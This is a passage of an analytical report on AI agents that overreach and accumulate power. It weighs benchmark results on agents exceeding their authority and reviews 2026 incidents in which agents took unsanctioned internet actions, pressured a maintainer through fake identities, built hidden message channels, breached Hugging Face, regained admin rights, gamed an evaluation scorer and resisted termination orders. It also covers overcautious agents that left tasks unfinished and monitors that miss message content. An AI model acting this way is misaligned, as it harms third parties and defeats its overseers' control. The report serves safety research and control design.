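The test scenarios are also worth checking, because a scenario can measure restraint only if it distinguishes cautious agents from overeager ones. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, run each scenario with three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They discard the scenario unless the overeager agent breaks rules that the cautious one follows.

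### Overreach in everyday tasks

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 test tasks, from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance and software. Each has a user's instruction, a definition of success, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise.

In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it overreaches by first using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

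Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Across these 24 configurations, agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| Runs compared | Rate of overreach |
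|---|---|
| Agent finished the task, or didn't | 19.1% and about 20% |
| Low reasoning effort, or high | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Overreach would cause direct harm, or wouldn't | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious planted text, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% and 21.6% |

Models that completed more tasks didn't reliably overreach less. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and still had the highest rates of overreach. Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes overreached without finishing the task. When asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, it searched the rest of the computer and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps. A firm that judges its agents only by whether they complete their tasks would miss overreach like GLM 5.3's.

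More reasoning didn't reliably reduce overreach either. Going from low to high effort changed the overreach rate in individual configurations by between -5.9 and +5.6 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The result on pressure is the most useful for designing tests. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure. In one version, planted text ordered the agent to overreach or forged an approval. In the other, the pressure was more ordinary, such as an approved procedure with more steps than the shortcut, or an old instruction that no longer applied. All four models overreached more in the ordinary version, perhaps because developers have worked hard on resistance to planted instructions. A firm that tests its agents only with attacks will therefore miss much of their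 overreach.

Agents that consulted the user overreached less, even after adjustment for model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may not have been the cause, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked mostly on tasks where the limit was easy to see. The simulated user also answered at once and refused every improper proposal, unlike tired reviewers who approve nearly everything. Requiring a random half of the agents to ask could settle whether asking reduces overreach.

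Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. Their tasks all descend from cases in which an agent had already overreached, so they are harder than a typical day's work. But the benchmark also misses some overreach, because it counts only the forbidden actions on each task's list, and its runs last about five minutes, which is too short for some kinds to develop. *SNARE* (2026) reports a very similar figure for coding agents, 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but it adapted its scenarios to provoke overreach, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

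### Reaching for the stronger tool

Agents can also take more authority than they need without breaking any instruction, by choosing the more powerful of two permitted tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues measure this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In one of them, a user asks an agent to record that an employee has a new manager, and any of six tools can make the change. Three work through the normal personnel system, while the other three use far more authority, for instance by writing directly to the database and skipping checks.

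The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a maintenance notice, but a second call would work. The powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns.

Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, FORTIS, which found substantial excess privilege among ten leading models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

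Errors made agents much less careful. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. The model behaved as though a maintenance notice suggested that the job needed more authority, which it doesn't.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios and confirmed the effect of the errors. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With the errors, it used one too early in 56.6%. A firm could therefore prevent some overreach by repairing unreliable tools, or by having its software retry a failed call before reporting the failure to the agent.

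Parkinson and colleagues also found a gap in the original measure. It stops counting once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second try would have succeeded. For some models this changes the picture completely:

| Model | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
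| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, though by the original measure it looks more restrained than Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This is safe, but it left about 80% of the scenarios unfinished.

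An agent that does nothing would get the best score on a test that measures only overreach. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of least-privilege controls to include wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users. They note that the field has no agreed criteria for these evaluations.

Making a lasting change when a temporary one would do is the kind of excess in ToolPrivBench that is closest to accumulating power. GPT-5.2 did this in 16.5% of the relevant scenarios and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in 6.6%, and it was the most common kind of excess for both. But each scenario ends within five turns, so the agent has no chance to use the change later.

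### Training and instructions

One might expect a model trained to refuse harmful requests to be careful with authority as well. Yang and colleagues tested this by applying AgentAlign, a training method that teaches agents to avoid harmful uses of tools, to two small models:

| Model | Harmful behaviour before and after training | Unneeded use of powerful tools before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
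| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The training worked well for its own purpose but had little effect on which tools the model chose. This makes sense because updating an employee's manager is a harmless request, so the model has nothing to refuse but still has to pick the weaker tool.

Training aimed directly at the problem did better. Yang and colleagues first gave models worked examples of comparing tools by privilege, then used reinforcement learning. The highest reward was for finishing the job with ordinary tools, and the largest penalty was for using a powerful tool without trying any ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. The training scenarios were new to the model but followed the same design as the test, so nobody knows how well the training carries over to real tools. The reward scheme also allows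 a powerful tool after enough attempts with ordinary ones, so some of the improvement could come from the model delaying its use of powerful tools instead of avoiding them.

Delay is what Parkinson and colleagues found when they tried a cheaper remedy. They added a label to each tool's description that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Their earlier proposal for permissions with a price would deduct such costs from a budget. Here the agent had no budget, so the cost was only information. They also tried an instruction to prefer tools with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level before moving up. For Qwen3.5-397B the results were:

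| Guidance | Powerful tool used too early | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools but hardly increased the share of jobs that the model finished without using those tools. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. With no guidance, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a powerful tool to force publication. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools and got three errors before using the powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

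The content of the labels mattered, because labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time didn't reduce early use in any of the eight models. But the costs didn't have to be exact. In a smaller test on two models, the labels kept most of their effect when random numbers replaced 30% of the costs.

The best guidance also varied by model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more jobs safely with the instruction alone than with both. Even with the best guidance, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of scenarios without a powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but can't replace it.

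### When the prompt states the limits

A firm that uses purpose binding has a written purpose for every task, so it could show that purpose to the agent. Qu and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, during which the agent might also delete the only copy of a password file. Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to.

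| Model, running in Claude Code | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

This helps the firm but makes tests harder to design. If the prompt spells out the limits, the test measures whether the agent can follow a list. It gives little evidence of how the agent will behave when the list omits something, as lists generally do. The firm should test the agent with the purpose worded exactly as it will be in use, and again with the purpose removed.

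The benefit may be smaller than it appears in the table. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, files and distractions, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. They had chosen the 76 scenarios by hand, and those scenarios were probably unusually sensitive to the statement.

The software around the model mattered even more in their full set of 500 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. But OpenHands had no such advantage in AuthorizationBench, where the three harnesses' average rates were between 18.1% and 19.7%. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so a firm can't safely rely on either result and has to test the model, harness and settings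 it will use.

### Whether any of this is power-seeking

The same overreach can have several explanations, and only one of them matches the theory of instrumental convergence. Imagine four things that the cost agent might do, and a change to the test that would make each one go away if the explanation were right:

| What the agent does | Likely explanation | Change that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
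| Uses administrator rights after the normal stop command fails | Convenience | Repair the command |
| Stops another department's servers, taking them for test servers | Misread scope | State the scope more clearly |
| Leaves a night-time job running | Careless persistence | Add a clean-up step |
| Reserves 300 server-hours that it has no use for yet | Gathering resources for later | Make the reserve expire before the next task |

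Most of the overreach in ToolPrivBench seems to happen because using extra authority is convenient. Agents overreach more when tools fail and less when someone tells them to retry. Much of the overreach in AuthorizationBench could come from agents misreading what they were authorized to do, since the pressures it tested included vague and outdated instructions. Both benchmarks give the agent one short task, so it has no later chance to use any power it gains.

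Researchers who study power-seeking often rely on indirect signs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, cites models' refusal to shut down as an example. Such signs are easy to misread. In a benchmark called SysAdmin, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of orders to abandon its task, even though they carried the correct security code. Its stated reason was that someone must have stolen the code and was trying to trick it. These refusals are a problem for anyone who needs to stop the agent, but they aren't evidence that it was trying to stay in control.

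Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ten jobs in a row, for a total of 2,800 tasks. They looked for agents that gained access, collected resources, hid their actions or resisted termination beyond what the job required. A language model flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the flag on 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%.

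Even these 40 are doubtful examples of power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often just started the next job in the queue before anyone assigned it. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier failures after being warned that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Azarm and colleagues class this as self-preservation, though a conscientious employee might do the same. The true rate could also be higher than 1.4%, because the researchers tuned the judging model to ignore unneeded administrator commands where these were standard practice.

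*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) offers better evidence about causes because it changes one feature of the situation at a time. It gives ten models seven office jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget and can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, it can borrow a more privileged account or disable the controls that would shut its machine down.

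The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate depended heavily on whether the shortcut was useful:

| Situation | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure can't succeed | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
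| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the closest these experiments come to testing the theory. With permission held constant, models took extra resources or control when doing so helped, and almost never otherwise. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference.

But the shortcut helped the agent do its assigned task. The researchers confirmed 83 of the cases by reading the logs. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In 69, it had opened a document that set out the limits, so ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases, though opening a document doesn't prove that the model took it in. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the user's interests.

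When the budget job had no permitted solution, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A firm should want the second response and can make it more likely. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs in which the official procedure couldn't succeed. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut this to 4 of 18, as did reminding them of the policy. This supports having a proper channel for requests, even if the firm expects to refuse many of them.

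Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a March 2026 experiment in which Hopman and others tested for self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings. The rates were again low, but they were very sensitive to prompt phrases that encouraged the model to act independently.

None of these experiments isolates the behaviour that matters most for accumulation, in which an agent gathers something it can't use now because it may help with a different task later. No other experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate it either. The closest is a customer-support job in *Instrumental Choices*, in which an agent could leave hidden notes for its future sessions. That job and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. Evidence for long-term power-seeking is therefore lacking partly because there are too few tests for it. Azarm and colleagues make a similar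 point about their own benchmark and suggest tasks that last days or weeks.

### Comparing grants that expire with grants that don't

A direct test of purpose binding would compare how much power similar agents accumulate with and without it. No such test appears to exist. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing how many unneeded permissions an agent holds under different rules for granting them.

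Their main measure counts the excess $E_t$ (the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need) at each step of a task instead of once per task, and adds up the counts over all $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |E_t|.$$

Suppose the cost agent reads the usage records, stops some servers and writes a report, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two it doesn't need at each step, for a total of 6. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission lasts for only one step, the total is 0.

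Yu and colleagues applied this to twelve scripted workflows of four to seven steps:

| Rule for granting permissions | Average total excess | Average permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that area of work | 117.3 | 22.3 |
| All that the task needs, from the start, with no expiry | 26.0 | 5.5 |
| Each permission when first needed, with no expiry | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 |

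The zeros follow from the design, because the software knew in advance what each step required. The table is still a useful guide to the size of the excess authority. A purpose-bound grant that covers a whole task and then expires would have an excess of 26.0 during the task, as in the second row, and leave no permissions afterwards. Most of the reduction from 117.3 comes from choosing the right permissions, and the expiry date only affects what remains after the task.

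Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on one email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it encountered planted instructions to send another to an outsider. It sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It finished its real work in every run. This is a tiny experiment on an old model, but it shows the mechanism working, because the attacker could not use the expired permission.

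However, the agents in these workflows had no chance to collect anything. To test accumulation properly, researchers could give each agent a series of twenty tasks, with some agents working under a standing role and others under purpose-bound grants. Spare servers, reusable credentials and scheduled jobs would be available throughout. After every task, the researchers would record everything the agent still held, including permissions, notes and running jobs. Parkinson and colleagues have proposed a related measure called "authority-time" for their priced permissions. It multiplies the amount of elevated authority an agent holds by how long the agent holds it.

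The things an agent kept would be useful in later tasks in only half the series. If its holdings grew faster in that half, that would be evidence that the agent was gathering them for later use. If holdings grew just as fast under purpose-bound grants as under a standing role, purpose binding would be limiting permissions but not accumulation.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm runs its own test 300 times and the cost agent never overreaches. If the true rate of overreach is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

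$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

So the firm can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. For $n$ clean runs, a good approximation to this upper bound is $3/n$:

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a firm that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day, an overreach rate of 1% would mean ten overreaches a day. If an agent does something really serious once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 300 runs has only a 26% chance of catching it, so tests of this size can detect frequent overreach without ruling out rare disasters.

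Independence between runs is hard to achieve. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had a clean record in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the failure rate if all the runs are independent. But the 168 runs consist of 56 situations repeated three times. If repeats always turned out the same way, there would be only 56 observations, and the bound would be 5.2%. If the outcome depended only on which of the seven jobs the agent had, there would be seven observations and a bound of 35%. The correct bound is somewhere in between, so a firm learns more from 300 different scenarios than from 30 repeated ten times.

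The small number of jobs also makes comparisons between models less certain. The two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 10.7 to 18.9 points. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed for the small number of jobs, it widened to 5.2 to 26.6 points.

The bound also assumes that the test catches every overreach. If it catches only half, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of about 2%. Azarm and colleagues checked their detector by instructing a model to seek power, and the detector flagged all 40 runs. This was sensible, but an agent told to grab privileges is easy to spot. A better check would plant subtle examples among the logs, such as one extra credential in an otherwise normal job.

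More runs don't help if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being in a test in only 11 of their 1,680 logs, but a model can suspect something without writing it down. The result also applies only to the model and settings that the firm tested, so the firm has to start counting clean runs again after any update to the model.

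For these reasons the firm should keep measuring after the agent starts work. The monitor already records every action it blocks, and an administrator can check for leftover credentials and jobs after each task. If the agent never tried to exceed its grant in 300 test runs but does so in 5% of real tasks, the firm should judge it by its behavior in the real tasks.

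## Ways of gaining power that permissions do not cover

Two incidents in July 2026 tested agents' restraint on the real internet. Both happened during evaluations of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Purpose binding could probably have prevented much of the first, in which agents misused access that was far wider than their task required. It would have been far less useful against the second, in which agents broke through the limits on their access.

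### Open access at the AI Security Institute

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, carried out 122 runs of a hacking exercise in simulated networks, using seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

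In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that some attempts came close to causing it and that only people's vigilance stopped them.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. But the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An expiry date wouldn't have removed those accounts, because they were on an outside service.

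No agent broke out of its test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls what happened an "authority failure", because the agents could do much more than anyone meant to authorise. Narrower permissions would probably have stopped most of what they did. AISI could have let the agents download tools from a short list of sites and blocked them from sending data anywhere else. It already had finer network controls in other evaluations. It had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and didn't revisit that decision soon enough. Its staff must now justify internet access each time, which is close to the first rule of purpose binding.

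Better instructions would also have helped, but not enough. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, but in others it had what it needed and still overreached. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

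### A narrow grant at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had something close to the narrow grant that AISI's agents lacked. They were also doing hacking exercises, but they had no direct internet access and were supposed to work alone. They could install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used this service to leave messages for one another, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

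OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message channel between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The team had six days on site and relied on AI agents to read most of the records.)

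Leaving a message required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. A stricter list of operations might have helped, but as Proposition 1 implies, a monitor that ignores content can't distinguish a message from ordinary use of a permitted channel.

Bhushan calls the OpenAI incident a "containment failure", in contrast to the one at AISI. The contrast is useful, but the OpenAI incident also began with agents misusing access they already had. The agents broke into things later, but OpenAI found that they built their first message channel in May with credentials it had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

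The agents found previously unknown flaws, and a reference monitor can't enforce grants on an agent that has got around it. Narrow grants leave fewer services to attack, but in this case one service was enough. The agents also found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Purpose binding restricts only the credentials that a firm issues. An outside service that receives someone else's working credential can't check the agent's purpose.

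Cleaning up afterwards was also hard. OpenAI incidentally erased the earlier message channel when it rebuilt the package service in early July, but agents had made a new one by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator rights. A firm that checks for leftover credentials a week after each task therefore has to search shared storage as well as the agent's own accounts.

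### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. The agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer also checked how they had found those answers, so they wanted to make the cheating look legitimate. The scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

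An AI model sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

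The investigators didn't check these labels in detail. By the same model's estimate, the main reason was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

Most of this fits the experiments on overreach, in which agents took extra authority to finish an assigned task. But the third row is closer to accumulation than anything in those experiments. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behavior, although the group still mostly wanted to pass the evaluation, and there is no sign that the agents wanted power to use afterward.

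The agents also accumulated power as a group, so one agent's record wouldn't have shown it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One agent with a limited budget sent its notes to another that had the same task and far more budget left. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few stopped for that reason. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Under Wei and Xiong's rules, a message from another agent could never widen a grant, but software outside the agent has to apply those rules. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some saw no way to alert anyone.

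Better instructions and surrounding software might have made a large difference. In a later test, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

The incident also shows why a grant needs a deadline as well as a goal, since a grant that ends only when the work is done never ends if the work is impossible. Before July, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel.

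### Influence, dependence, knowledge and trust

An agent can also gain power without breaking into anything or receiving a single new permission.

**Persuading people** lets an agent act through their permissions. The cost agent can't spend money, but it sends the finance team a report each month. Suppose the report recommends buying capacity, and the finance clerk approves nearly every such recommendation, just as Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt. The agent then has nearly as much control over those purchases as it would with the purchasing account. Its grant can limit whom it writes to, and the log can keep a copy of every report, but the clerk can't tell from either that the agent left out a cheaper option. The clerk therefore needs another source for the figures.

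**Becoming hard to replace** weakens the firm's ability to take permissions away. After the cost agent has run for a month, the site engineer could take over its work in two days. After a year, when nobody else remembers why certain servers are exempt from the night-time shutdown, the takeover might need 30 days. At $600 a day, the cost of replacing the agent has risen from $1,200 to $18,000, and a firm that looks only at money would tolerate trouble costing up to that amount before replacing it. Each grant may still expire on time, but the firm will renew it because it has no good alternative.

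Twelve renewals in a row amount to a standing role, and the ledger would show them. The firm could then test its dependence on the agent by giving the job to a person or a different agent for one week each quarter and measuring how long the handover takes.

**Learning facts** gives an agent an advantage that it keeps after its permissions are revoked. The cost agent may lose access to the bills in June and still know in December which departments have money to spare. Purpose binding helps by limiting what the agent reads. Wiping its memory also helps, unless it can store notes elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents noticed that occasional resets were returning them to an earlier state, some apparently began to back up their notes on the message channel.

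**Earning trust** is harder to judge, because a good record is often a sensible reason to give someone more responsibility. Suppose the firm initially sees a 1% chance that the cost agent is the kind that would misuse the purchasing account. The agent then completes 300 small tasks without overreaching. If $c$ is the chance that a bad agent would have such a clean record, and a good agent always would, the chance that this agent is bad becomes

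$$\frac{0.01\,c}{0.01\,c + 0.99}.$$

A bad agent that overreaches in 1% of small tasks has about a 5% chance of a clean record, so a clean record lowers the firm's estimate from 1% to about 0.05%. But a bad agent that waits for something worth taking would have a clean record every time, so $c$ is 1 and the estimate stays at 1% however many small tasks the agent completes.

In principle, purpose binding is fairly good at keeping an agent from gaining power by earning trust. An agent that doesn't need the purchasing account for its current task doesn't get it, however well it has behaved. In practice, the people who write the agent's next purpose will know its record and may make that purpose broader because of it.

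### Power that people hand over

People may give an agent more power because doing so is profitable. Suppose a cloud provider's best discounts last one day, but a firm's finance clerk takes two days to approve a purchase. Letting the agent that manages cloud costs buy capacity without approval would save $3,000 a month, so the firm declares a new purpose that includes buying capacity. The agent gains this power without asking for it, persuading anyone or exceeding its authority. If competitors do the same, a firm that refuses will have higher costs.

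Further decisions of this kind could produce the following record:

| Quarter | Declared purpose | Permissions needed | Permissions held | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop idle test servers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Reduce the cost of all test systems | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Manage the firm's cloud capacity | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The agent has four times as many permissions as it started with, but the excess $E_t$ stays zero because each new purpose needs everything the agent holds. Tests for overreach would detect nothing either. Turner and colleagues' POWER measure would reflect the change. A firm that can't calculate POWER can at least compare each grant with the agent's *first* purpose as well as its current one.

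Even if Thorstad is right that agents won't pursue power very far, their owners may keep giving it to them, so the disputes about instrumental convergence hardly matter here. Each handover may be a good decision, but people usually judge handovers one at a time, by the immediate saving. If an agent takes over purchase approvals, for example, the change becomes expensive to reverse once the clerk who used to approve purchases has moved to another job.

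### Whether a purpose restrains the principal

The firm using an agent writes the agent's purpose, so it can always write a broader one. It can change "stop idle test servers" to "manage our cloud capacity" without answering to a court. This is the main difference from purpose binding in data protection law, where the limit applies to the powerful party and someone else enforces it, as the Constitutional Court did with West Germany's census law.

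Purpose binding could even help a principal with bad intentions. A manager who wanted to take control of a company would benefit from agents that stuck closely to the manager's purposes and ignored everyone else's.

A firm can partly restrain itself by applying separation of duties to purposes. The manager whose budget benefits from a broader purpose could propose it, but someone outside the department would have to approve it. The firm could also borrow the European rule on compatible uses. If a new purpose weren't compatible with the original one, the agent would start with no permissions instead of adding to its existing ones. Fixed limits, such as the $500 monthly cap in the payment system, would apply regardless of the purpose.

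The chief executive could override all of this, but someone would have to write down the new purpose and sign it, and an auditor, insurer or regulator could later ask why. At AISI, by contrast, open internet access was the default for that kind of evaluation, so nobody had to justify it again as models improved.

### Which routes purpose binding closes

The table assumes that the firm derives permissions carefully, checks every action outside the agent and keeps a ledger across tasks:

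| Route to power | Effect of purpose binding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining permissions the task doesn't need | Blocks | The purpose doesn't cover them |
| Keeping permissions after the task | Blocks | They expire with the grant |
| Misusing open access, as at AISI | Blocks most of it | The grant names sites and operations, though misuse of a permitted site can continue |
| Collecting permissions over many tasks | Slows | The agent never holds them all at once, but keeps some of what they produced |
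| Breaking the software that enforces grants, as at OpenAI | Misses | The checks no longer apply to the agent |
| Using credentials found elsewhere | Misses | The outside service doesn't know the agent's purpose |
| Sending messages through a permitted service | Misses | The monitor ignores their content |
| Persuading people | Makes visible | The log keeps requests and reports, though not what they leave out |
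| Becoming hard to replace | Makes visible | The ledger shows repeated renewals |
| Learning useful facts | Slows | The agent reads less, but nobody can take back what it has read |
| Earning trust | Slows | A grant depends on need, not on the agent's record |
| Receiving power because it pays | Makes visible | Someone has to write and sign a broader purpose |

A defender of purpose binding can reply that slowing an agent down or making its gains visible is very useful even where prevention fails. If staff have a 30% chance of spotting a problem each day, one extra day gives them a 30% chance to stop it in time, and five extra days give them an 83% chance. A declared purpose also makes problems easier to spot. Thousands of messages in a package service look much stranger to a reviewer who knows that agents may use it only to install software.

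Both incidents partly support this reply. AISI stopped its evaluation within about an hour of a security alert, although the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI has a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

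But people also have to act on what they see. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the evaluation and the channel, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A firm could similarly suspend the cost agent's grant whenever nobody can explain within 30 minutes how a suspicious action serves the declared purpose.
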